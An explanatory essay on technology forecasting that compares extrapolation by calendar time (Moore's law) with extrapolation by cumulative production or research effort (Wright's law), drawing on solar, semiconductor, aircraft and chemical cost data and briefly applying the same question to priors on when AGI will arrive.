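# Forecasting technology by elapsed time or by cumulative production and effort

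## Two ways to measure how far a technology has come

Technological forecasting estimates how cheap or capable a technology will be in the future. Most quantitative forecasts extend a past trend. Forecasters can measure that trend against time, or against how much of the product people have made or how much work they have put into it. For solar panels, a forecaster using time would calculate how much the price fell each year and assume it will keep falling at that rate. A forecaster using production would instead calculate how much the price fell each time the world's cumulative output doubled.

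Suppose spending on a technology doubles, and output doubles with it. A forecaster who extrapolates by date has no reason to change the forecast, while one who extrapolates by cumulative production should expect progress to come sooner. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) discusses the same situation for solar power. If the growth of panel production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under the production rule and at an unchanged rate under the calendar rule.

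### Costs, quantities and logarithms

Unit cost is the cost of one standard unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity or a tonne of aluminium. Nagy and colleagues used it to compare forecasting rules because it applies to very different goods, though they concede that it is crude. For example, it doesn't capture how differently a transistor in a modern chip performs from an early stand-alone one. Researchers also often lack cost data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) often uses prices instead for its 51 products, which biases the trend whenever prices and costs change at different rates.

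Long price series need a correction for inflation. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put at about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, so the real price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, compared with about 310 before the correction. A common correction divides each price by the GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, preferred it to industry-specific indices because a single index removes general inflation and preserves the ratio between any two prices in the same year. In their data, the corrected price of American coal fluctuated between 1882 and 2006 with no long-term trend.

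Annual production is the number of units made in a year, and cumulative production is the running total to date. Forecasters call this total experience and use it as a proxy for accumulated effort and learning. Records rarely begin with the first unit, so forecasters have to estimate earlier production. Lafond and colleagues assumed that output had always grown at its average recorded rate. The earlier total is then the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate, so a product with 100 units in that year and 5% annual growth starts with 2,000 units of experience. The estimate of cumulative production depends more on this assumption when growth is slow. In the extreme case, milk, output grew by less than 1% a year, and estimated cumulative production did not double over the 78-year record. Any figure for milk's improvement "per doubling" is therefore an extrapolation.

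Costs and quantities in these records can range over several orders of magnitude, which is one reason to plot their logarithms. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a fall from $100 to $50 covers the same distance as a fall from $1 to 50 cents. A cost that falls by a constant percentage each year forms a straight line against time, which is easy to fit and extend. A forecast of twice the actual cost also misses by the same distance as a forecast of half the actual cost.

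### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its generalised form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

y = B exp(−mt)

The equation log y = log B − mt relates unit cost y to time t in years, where B is the cost at time zero and m is the rate of decline. Plotted against the date, log y is a straight line. The equation does not include production, research or spending. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated m at 0.121 over 41 years, a fall of about 11% a year.

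Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a narrower claim about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and its package more widely, but beyond that number too many chips came out faulty. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the number at 50, reported that it was doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin, since according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* he had drawn his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, or by about 37% a year. As Farmer and Lafond recount, other researchers generalised the idea when they found exponential improvement in other computer hardware, such as hard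 drives, and then in many products unrelated to computing, mostly at much slower rates.

Wright's law is older, and under it unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

y = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w is the experience exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log B − w log x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each law has two constants to estimate, and neither is more flexible than the other.

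Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the relationship between cost and cumulative output in 1936. His graphs, as Mishina describes them in *Learning by New Experiences*, plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence. Mishina suspects that Wright attached little importance to using cumulative output rather than the rate of output. Airplanes took so long to build, and buyers wanted so few (under 150 in one of Wright's cases, under 40 in another), that a monthly rate was hardly practical to measure.

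Forecasters now apply Wright's relationship more broadly than he did. His conjecture covered a given model of airplane made in a given plant, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out, whereas a solar forecast applies it to an entire world industry. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) add that Wright measured the average cost of all units so far, while most later work uses the cost of the latest units. Over a long production run, the two measures have nearly the same exponent, provided w is below 1. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care to avoid the term "learning curve", although the idea that organisations learn had figured in military procurement for at least a decade. The Boston Consulting Group introduced the name "experience curve" in 1966 for the behaviour of overall cost, to distinguish this from the familiar decline in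 labour hours on repetitive tasks, according to Henderson in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*.

### From exponent to learning rate

The exponent w is hard to interpret by itself, so most writers quote the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. Under the law, doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.380. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Ten doublings at that rate would reduce the price to about 7% of its initial value.

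Suppose factories have made 1,000 units of a product with the same exponent and are making 100 a year. Under Wright's law, another year at that pace raises the total by 10% and lowers cost by 3.6%. If the factories double their output, the year raises the total by 20% and lowers cost by 6.7%. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage either way. If output stays at 100 units a year, the total takes ten years to double, then twenty, then forty, so under Wright's law cost falls by a smaller percentage each year. Historically, output has tended to grow exponentially, with doublings at roughly even intervals, which is why the two laws usually give similar forecasts.

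A rough learning rate needs only two data points. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* lists 0.3 megawatts of cumulative solar capacity at $106.09 a watt in 1976, and 578,553 megawatts at about $0.38 in 2019. That is 20.9 doublings and a 281-fold fall in price, so each doubling divided the price by about 1.31, a fall of 24%. (The footnote there arrives at 19.3% through a slip: it enters 0.31 in the formula as the exponent, which is actually about 0.39.)

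Published rates for solar differ, and a forecast based on Wright's law can depend heavily on which years are used to estimate the rate. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives 26.7% per doubling. The ITRPV, an industry roadmap, gives 26.0% for 1976 to 2025 but 40.8% for 2006 to 2025, as reported in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. After five more doublings, the lower ITRPV rate would leave the price at 22% of its present level and the higher one at 7%.

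The rate also depends on what one measures. Mishina fitted the curve to direct labour hours per airframe, rather than cost, for the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The exponent was 0.472, or a fall of 27.9% per doubling. Hours per airframe fell by almost 90%, from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell by only about 40% between the first production bomber and the last. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and the airplane had improved in the meantime.

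### Testing a forecast on the past

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. In-sample fit describes how close the curve comes to the data used to draw it, while out-of-sample accuracy describes how close it comes to data the forecaster did not use. Adding a term to an equation cannot worsen in-sample fit, but it can make out-of-sample accuracy much worse. Nagy and colleagues found this problem in a model from the economist William Nordhaus, which puts time and cumulative production into one equation. The model fitted past costs well, but its forecasts had such large and inconsistent errors that the researchers dropped it from their comparison. They took this as a sign of over-fitting and as evidence of how hard it is to separate learning from outside sources of progress.

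Researchers usually measure out-of-sample accuracy with a hindcast, which avoids waiting decades for results. They pick a past year, say 1990, set aside all later data, fit the law to the rest and forecast the cost in each year from 1991 to the end of the record. The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. They then repeat the exercise from 1991 and later starting years, and pool the errors across many technologies.

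The forecasting procedure affects the scores. Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to all the earlier years and took the forecast from the fitted line, even when the latest observed cost was far from it. Lafond and colleagues normally used only the last five year-to-year changes and started each forecast from the latest observed cost. Farmer and Lafond, who also start from the latest cost, report that this makes forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. They argue that out-of-sample tests matter most when the model is partly wrong, and a law with two constants is bound to be partly wrong about something as complicated as technological change.

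Even with better data, the two laws would be hard to compare in this way because they forecast different things. Moore's law forecasts cost at a given date, while Wright's law forecasts cost at a given level of cumulative production. To forecast cost at a given date with Wright's law, a forecaster must first assume how much producers will have made by then. The result is a conditional forecast, meaning one that takes some other quantity as given. Moore's law gives an unconditional forecast because its only input is the date.

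In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues supplied Wright's law with the production that actually followed. This common practice isolates the link between experience and cost, but it uses information that a real forecaster would lack. With an exponent of 0.38, someone who expects twice as much cumulative production as factories go on to deliver will forecast a price about 23% too low, even if the law holds exactly. A good score in such a test therefore shows only how well Wright's law forecasts cost when future production is known. A government considering a subsidy does want a forecast that is conditional on production, because it needs to know what will happen to cost if output rises. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts and, provided that experience really does cause costs to fall, Wright's law for policy.

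### Why a prior needs a unit

Estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive also involve a choice between dates and effort. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. It has no agreed threshold, and Cunningham (2025) observes that AI capabilities in general lack a standard definition. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an outcome before considering a particular body of evidence. Here, it is the probability of AGI by each future date, before looking closely at current systems.

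Cost curves bear only indirectly on a prior for when AGI will arrive, since they track a gradual decline and AGI is a threshold. But both require a choice between measuring by elapsed time and measuring by cumulative production or effort. One way to build the prior starts from past failure. People have tried to make machines think since the 1950s, and for most or all of that time, depending on the definition, they have not produced AGI. The more attempts have failed, the less likely the next one is to succeed. Counting the failures requires deciding what counts as one attempt, which might be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or a fixed amount of computation.

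Measuring progress by effort instead of years can change a forecast considerably. For example, researchers might have tried and failed to develop a technology for seventy years, with effort doubling every decade from 1 unit in the first to 64 in the seventh, for a total of 127. If the doubling continues, the next decade will bring 128 units. That decade would add only one-seventh to the years of research but slightly more than double the total effort, so measuring by effort implies many more chances of success in that decade.

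## The case for counting calendar time

Calendar time is easy to measure, and nobody has to forecast it. Planners can fit a time trend using past costs alone, and it forecasts the cost in a given year, which is what most of them want. Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and has no long-term price trend. If panels keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, the probability that they are the cheaper option passes one-half around 2024.

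Forecasting cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which may be harder to predict than cost. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. Solar shipments, for example, levelled off in 2025 after decades of growth, according to the ITRPV roadmap.

Time alone doesn't make a technology cheaper. The price of coal has stayed flat, and the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled over the decades for which Farmer and Lafond had data. A forecaster therefore has to estimate a separate rate of cost change for each technology, and the case for counting calendar time depends on whether those rates persist.

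### Moore's law as a random walk

An extrapolation is more useful if it comes with a tested estimate of its error, which expert forecasts seldom include. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond wanted a version of Moore's law that would let them calculate the likely error in advance.

Researchers who fit a straight line to log cost treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead treated log cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

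y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, and is negative when costs fall. The shock n(t) is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, which measures how erratic the technology's cost is. Shocks are permanent in this model, so one that raises the cost by 30% this year also raises the forecast for every later year by 30%.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest log cost and add τ times the estimated drift. Their estimate of the drift is the average of the last m yearly changes, which works out as the total change over the period divided by m. (Here m is a number of years, whereas in the usual equation for Moore's law it is the rate of decline.)

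The forecast can miss for two reasons. One is that new shocks will arrive before the target date. Each adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ years of shocks add K²τ. The other is that the estimated drift will be slightly wrong. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, it multiplies that variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up:

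variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ equals m. If a forecaster has data on five yearly changes and looks more than five years ahead, error in the estimated trend therefore adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. More data shrinks only the second term, which comes from that trend error.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which is a factor of 1.7 in price. The central forecast is a fall from $0.82 a watt in 2013 to $0.30 in 2023, with about a two-thirds chance of a 2023 price between $0.18 and $0.52. With only five yearly changes and the same K, the bracket would be 30 and the range would be $0.13 to $0.69.

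K is also an estimate, which matters when data are scarce. The expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3) when measured against the estimated K rather than its true value. That factor is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.07 for 33.

### Six thousand forecasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy technologies, consumer goods and foods. The rate of decline varied widely, with costs falling by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors and about 2% for aluminium. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which the researchers had no prior reason to expect.

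Many of the series had only 15 or 20 data points, too few to test the formula on any one technology. But the formula predicts how large the errors should be relative to K at each horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from DNA sequencing with errors from milk. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so that a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to precede another. Statisticians call this positive autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the following year:

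y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors, so a shock of 10% is followed by roughly another 6% the next year. This carryover nearly doubles the variance over long horizons. The central forecast stays the same, but the ten-year range for solar widens to between $0.15 and $0.62.

The evidence for this value of θ is weaker than the close match suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors it was supposed to explain. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which was too low to account for the errors. Still, one value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and there was no guarantee that any would. The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept those that had improved over their whole record, and a forecaster at the start of the record could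 not have known which ones would.

Their test of older data is the most directly relevant to forecasting by elapsed time. Forecast errors shrank as the researchers lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology improves at a stable rate. If those rates changed unpredictably, data from 15 years ago would make forecasts worse. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

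### The solar forecast since 2013

Starting from the 2013 price, the model corrected for autocorrelation gives a central forecast of about $0.15 a watt for solar modules in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Without the correction, it would have been about 1%.

For 2019, the same model gives a central forecast of $0.45. Our World in Data lists a price of about $0.38 for that year, which is somewhat less in 2013 money. Module prices had therefore fallen by around 12% a year instead of the forecast 10%, and the forecast was too high by a fifth or a little more. That error is well within one standard deviation, but the test is lenient, since any price between $0.16 and $1.29 would have fallen within the 95% range. The result gives some support to the central trend,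 but six years of one technology can't show whether the error range is the right width.

### Ideas from other industries and from science

A count of solar panels produced leaves out work in other industries that makes panels cheaper, an effect economists call a spillover. A time trend includes spillovers as long as that work continues at its usual pace. This is the main theoretical argument for forecasting by elapsed time.

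*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) discusses Orville and Wilbur Wright's work on controlling an airplane. The brothers thought of flying as similar to cycling, in which the rider must constantly keep control. They watched birds adjust their wing tips, and a twisted cardboard box helped them work out how to warp a wing. None of these ideas came from experience of making airplanes.

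Basnet and Magee built a model in which every industry draws on one pool of operating ideas, such as using total internal reflection to send light along a fibre, a principle also used in microscopy and fingerprinting. In each period the ideas pair off, and each pair has a probability P of producing a new idea. A pool of N ideas makes N/2 pairs and gains PN/2 new ideas, so it grows by a factor of 1 + P/2. If P is 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% per period, and the growth compounds. In the model, science keeps the combinations from running out by supplying new basic ideas, and technology gives science better instruments.

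The model also explains why technologies improve at different rates. In some products, a change to one component disturbs many others, which makes new ideas harder to use. All else equal, an industry in which each component affects four others improves half as fast as one in which each affects two. Both still improve by a constant percentage per period.

However, this constant percentage depends on the assumption that each idea takes part in one attempted combination per period on average. Inventors must therefore make more attempts as the pool grows. If they could make only a fixed number a year, the pool would grow by the same number of ideas each year and the percentage would shrink. In the model, spillovers could sustain a steady yearly rate only if inventive activity keeps expanding.

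Patents offer some direct evidence that technologies borrow from one another. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, report that about 90% of the patents cited within a typical technology belong to other technologies. A count of one product's output would miss this outside knowledge. However, their earlier research found no sign that patents drawing on a broader range of knowledge were more important within their own field.

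### Improvement before production

Some technologies improve before anyone sells them, which is a problem for forecasts based on cumulative production. While commercial output is zero, cumulative production doesn't grow, so Wright's law gives no reason to expect progress. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines how 13 science-based technologies nevertheless improved rapidly at this stage. In a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk attributes most of their rapid improvement to new materials that make better use of some physical phenomenon.

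Superconductors are a clear case of progress through materials. They lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature, and a higher critical temperature makes them easier to use. Making more of an existing superconductor does not raise its critical temperature, so progress requires a different material. The record critical temperature rose about 10% a year between 1970 and 1995, according to *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). That estimate rests on seven data points, and an exponential trend fits them less well than it fits the data for any of the other 29 technologies in the collection.

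Cases like these show that a technology can improve without sales, but not that it can improve without work. Funk classes the improvements before commercialisation as applied research and development, in which scientists and engineers search for better designs. Someone who counted researcher-years instead of units sold could easily explain them. Separate evidence is needed to show that research effort causes improvement, but Funk and Magee's technologies are at least as consistent with that explanation as with one based on elapsed time.

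### Improvement without exponential growth in patents

Comparing time with patents comes closer to testing effort itself. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, tracked 28 technologies using measures of performance such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, with the number of patents as their main measure of effort. They tested how well each technology's performance fit an exponential trend in time and how well it fit a power law in patents, which has the same form as Wright's law but with patents in place of production.

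The time trend fit the data much better than the power law in patents. It accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance (an R² above 0.7) in all 28 technologies, while the power law accounted for less than half in nine of them. An earlier version of the work, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), reports that performance improved exponentially even in technologies whose patents had not grown exponentially. If patents track effort well, this is a serious problem for the view that progress follows effort.

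Triulzi and Magee later published the underlying data with their own estimates of the yearly rates, which range from about 3% to 92% across the same 28 technologies. The table shows eight of them.

| Technology | Measure of performance | Improvement per year | Doubling time | R² of time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 92% | 1.1 years | 0.93 |
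| Wireless telecommunications | Data rate | 66% | 1.4 years | 0.86 |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 44% | 1.9 years | 0.97 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 34% | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 10% | 7.3 years | 0.94 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7% | 9.9 years | 0.95 |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 6% | 12 years | 0.82 |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3% | 22 years | 0.84 |

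These fits slightly overstate how well time predicts progress. To estimate the rates, Triulzi and Magee kept only observations that set a new record. A series of records can only go up, and almost any series that only goes up will correlate well with the date. Several of the series are also very short, with five observations each for fuel cells and 3D printing.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies keep some inventions secret, and some discoveries cannot be patented. More importantly, patents are a result of research, so if each new patent took more work than the last, research effort could grow exponentially while the number of patents did not. The nine poor fits may therefore mean that effort matters less than its supporters think, or only that patents measure it poorly.

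A comparison across technologies has the same weakness. Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016) to their earlier article puts the correlation between a technology's total number of patents and its rate of improvement at 0.38, so the number of patents accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rates. The average number of citations that patents received in their first three years correlated much more strongly with the rate, at 0.76, so what inventors found seems to have mattered more than how many patents they filed.

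One finding from the 2016 paper supports using calendar time whether or not patents are a good measure of effort. For integrated circuits, Magee and colleagues also had data on production and revenue, and the exponent they estimated depended on which measure of effort they used, while the yearly rate did not. A forecast based on effort can therefore change with the choice of measure.

The 2014 version of the paper concludes that Moore's law better describes long-term change across successive designs, while experience curves may be more relevant to a single design made in one factory, which is the setting Theodore Wright studied. Across an industry, new designs replace old ones, and the number of old units made may have little to do with how good the new ones are.

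### How long a constant rate can last

Information technology's yearly rate of improvement has risen over a century or more. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. The computing series ran from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. In all six series, the doubling time had become shorter, and the researchers could reject a simple exponential trend.

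They fitted a curve with an extra constant, λ, that determines whether the rate changes:

performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

α and β set the level and pace of the trend. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls steadily until it reaches zero on some future date, when performance would be infinite. All six estimates of λ were negative. The researchers point out that such a trend has to break down before that date, since infinite performance is impossible. Their estimates of the date were also too uncertain to be useful.

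Other curves fit about as well. One, made up of two exponential trends with a sudden change of rate between them, scored slightly better on five of the six measures. Nagy and colleagues still expected it to forecast poorly, because a rate that has changed once could change again. They also warned that all of these curves were fitted in-sample and might not predict anything. The evidence against a constant rate is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

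A gradual acceleration can still be hard to notice over a couple of decades. Suppose performance doubles every ten years in 1900 and λ is −0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. The doubling time then shortens by about 0.07 years each year and reaches three years by 2000. A forecaster in 1900 who assumed a constant rate would underestimate performance in 1920 by only about 10%. The same forecaster would expect ten doublings by 2000 instead of 17, and would underestimate performance that year by a factor of more than 100.

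That may be why Farmer and Lafond found stable rates in forecasts of up to 20 years, while the same field looks so different over a century. They cite the evidence of acceleration themselves, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

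## The case for counting cumulative production or research effort

The argument for counting cumulative production or research effort is that people improve a technology by making it and studying it, and the pace of both can change. A calendar forecast leaves out such changes. If it assumes that solar panels get 10% cheaper each year, it predicts a 65% fall in price over ten years, even if every factory and laboratory in the industry is shut throughout. Forecasters who extrapolate by date assume that work will continue at about the usual pace, so they are using the date as a stand-in for the work. Counting production or research effort would measure that work more directly.

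The economist Kenneth Arrow made an early version of this argument in 1962, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Robert Solow and other economists had shown that more machinery could not account for the long-run rise in output, and had filled the gap with technological progress that depended only on time. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow objected that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and give policymakers nothing to adjust. If progress depends instead on production or research effort, a government can speed it up by buying more solar panels or paying for more research.

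### Practice, equipment and scale

The simplest way production can lower costs is through practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, point to psychology experiments on tasks such as rolling cigars and reading inverted text. The time people take often falls as a power of the number of repetitions, the same form as Wright's law. The experimenter decides how much people practise, so the direction of causation is clear.

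Arrow concluded from such research that people learn by solving new problems, and gain less and less from repeating old ones. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment instead of output, reasoning that new machines keep giving people new problems to solve. In his best-known example, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per worker-hour rose by almost 2% a year. Arrow attributed the gain to experience, but by his own measure the ironworks gained no experience in those years. We also can't tell from a yearly rate alone whether experience or elapsed time was responsible.

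Organisations learn, as individuals do. In a 2013 study of a car plant, Levitt and colleagues found that workers on one shift passed on what they had learned to those on another. But gains from new equipment can be mistaken for learning. An early study of American Liberty ships attributed a large fall in labour per ship to individual and organisational learning. Thompson later collected better data on capital and attributed most of the fall to added equipment.

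Equipment may also explain some of the progress that a time trend seems to capture. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recount that Bahk and Gort (1993) found in plant-level data that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for the age of each plant's equipment. Progress that had seemed to come to all plants with time apparently came from new machines, which someone had to design and build. This supports the view that time alone does not cause progress, although the study is one of several in which adding a time trend made the estimates unstable.

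Economies of scale are a separate mechanism. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year and spends $10 more on each unit. At 100,000 units a year, each unit costs $20. Doubling output cuts that by 25%, to $15, but the next two doublings cut it by only 17% and 10%. Odam and de Vries (2019), in *Innovation Modelling and Multi-Factor Learning in Wind Energy Technology*, warn that scale is therefore unlikely to deliver the same percentage saving over several orders of magnitude, and that forecasters who treat it as learning will overestimate future savings.

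Savings from scale also depend on current output. If the factory's output falls back to 100,000 units, the cost per unit returns to $20 even though cumulative production has kept rising.

### Searching for better designs

Practice and scale help explain why costs fall as output grows, but not why they fall by a constant percentage with each doubling. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) derived that pattern by modelling improvement as trial and error.

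In the simplest version, a product has one component, whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Engineers try designs at random and keep a new one only if it is cheaper. When the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average. At 0.05, one in twenty succeeds, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts, the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so in the long run doubling the number of attempts halves the cost.

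Now suppose a product has many components, each of which affects d components, counting itself. An attempt now gives all d of them new costs, and the engineers keep the change only if the group's total cost falls. If each component currently costs 0.1, the chance of success is 10% when d is 1, 2% when d is 2, and only 0.45% when d is 3. In the long run:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find cheaper versions of a single component, and equals 1 when the possible costs are evenly spread. When γ is 1, a product in which each component affects three has a learning rate of about 21% per doubling of attempts, which is typical of real products. If each component affects six, the rate is 11%. The total number of components doesn't change the long-run rate, though larger designs take longer to reach it.

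In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can make a component cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast its cost falls. The component whose cost falls most slowly eventually makes up most of the product's cost and limits how fast the total can fall. In simulations of seven-component products with one such bottleneck, costs changed little for long periods and then fell suddenly by a large amount. When four components were equally slow to improve, costs fell much more steadily.

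The model counts attempts, which may not track the number of units made. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that attempts are hard to measure, and list cumulative production, investment, research spending and even time as possible proxies. Their result therefore supports counting effort but does not show that production is the best measure of it. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, cost falls by a smaller percentage each year. For cost to fall by a constant percentage each year, attempts must grow exponentially. Basnet and Magee's model of shared ideas, which supports using calendar time, also requires inventive activity to keep expanding.

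The engineers in the model are less capable than real ones because they remember nothing from failed attempts and each new design is unrelated to the current one. McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better, and note that the predictions could change if each attempt built on the existing design. They propose testing the model by comparing the complexity of real designs with their historical learning rates. However, γ may also differ between technologies, and researchers have no good way to measure it separately.

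### What production stands for

Even when costs fall steadily as production accumulates, production may not be the cause. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company. They then used the company's detailed cost and research records, and information from its staff, to explain why some costs had fallen faster than others. Costs were most closely related to production experience for the chemicals that the company had singled out for specific initiatives, particularly research on manufacturing processes. Production experience had generally neither motivated nor informed that research.

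The connection between cumulative production and lower costs came from expected sales. A research project that saves $1 per kilogram is worth $10,000 a year for a chemical that sells 10,000 kilograms a year, and $1 million for one that sells a million. Managers will put their researchers on the second chemical. Products that have sold well in the past are usually expected to keep selling well, so the company's records can show a learning curve even if nobody learned anything from making the chemicals.

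The distinction between past and expected output matters to a forecaster when the two diverge. A large one-off order adds to cumulative production but gives managers little reason to invest in a cheaper process, whereas a credible promise of future orders gives them a reason before anyone has made an extra unit. Under Wright's law, costs would fall after the one-off order but not after the promise, while Sinclair and colleagues' account suggests the reverse. However, their evidence comes from one company, and process research may matter less for products that depend on skilled assembly.

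Sales can also pay for research. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites evidence that solar manufacturers used revenue from selling modules to finance research and development. Production then lowers costs indirectly, and the effect should depend on how much of the revenue companies spend on research.

Production and research effort also do not always increase together. The technologies Funk and Magee studied improved through research before they had any sales. Research can raise unit costs by making products better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of Indian firms by Dosi and colleagues (2017), in which research-intensive sectors tended to have negative learning rates, meaning unit costs rose with experience. The study did not adjust costs for quality, so if research made a product better but more expensive to produce, the increase would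 have counted as a failure to learn.

### Adding research to the curve

Some economists put production and research into one equation, called a two-factor learning curve:

y = A x^(−w) K^(−v)

As before, y is unit cost and x is cumulative production, or installed capacity for power plants. A is a constant. K is the knowledge stock, a running total of research in which old work gradually loses its value:

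K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t−1) + R(t−s)

R is yearly research spending, s is the delay before research becomes useful, and δ is the share of knowledge that becomes obsolete each year. If δ is 3% and spending stays constant, the stock of knowledge levels off at about 33 years' worth of spending. Cumulative production would keep rising under constant yearly output, so the two measures can diverge even when neither output nor research spending changes.

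Each factor has its own learning rate. Economists call the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative capacity "learning by doing", and the fall per doubling of the stock of knowledge "learning by searching" or "learning by research". For wind power, Klaassen and Miketa estimated 5.4% for learning by doing and 12.6% for learning by searching. Doubling both capacity and knowledge would therefore lower cost by about 17%. A forecaster using a one-factor curve might expect that whole reduction from building more turbines, but doubling capacity alone would lower cost by only 5.4%.

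Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, compared the two kinds of curve for 12 electricity technologies. The table gives the rates for six of them, as percentage falls in cost per doubling.

| Technology | Doing, one-factor curve | Doing, two-factor curve | Research, two-factor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar thermal | 22.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Offshore wind | 8.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
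| Onshore wind | 15.7% | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Small hydropower | 2.8% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Nuclear (light water reactors) | 53.2% | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Conventional lignite | 7.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

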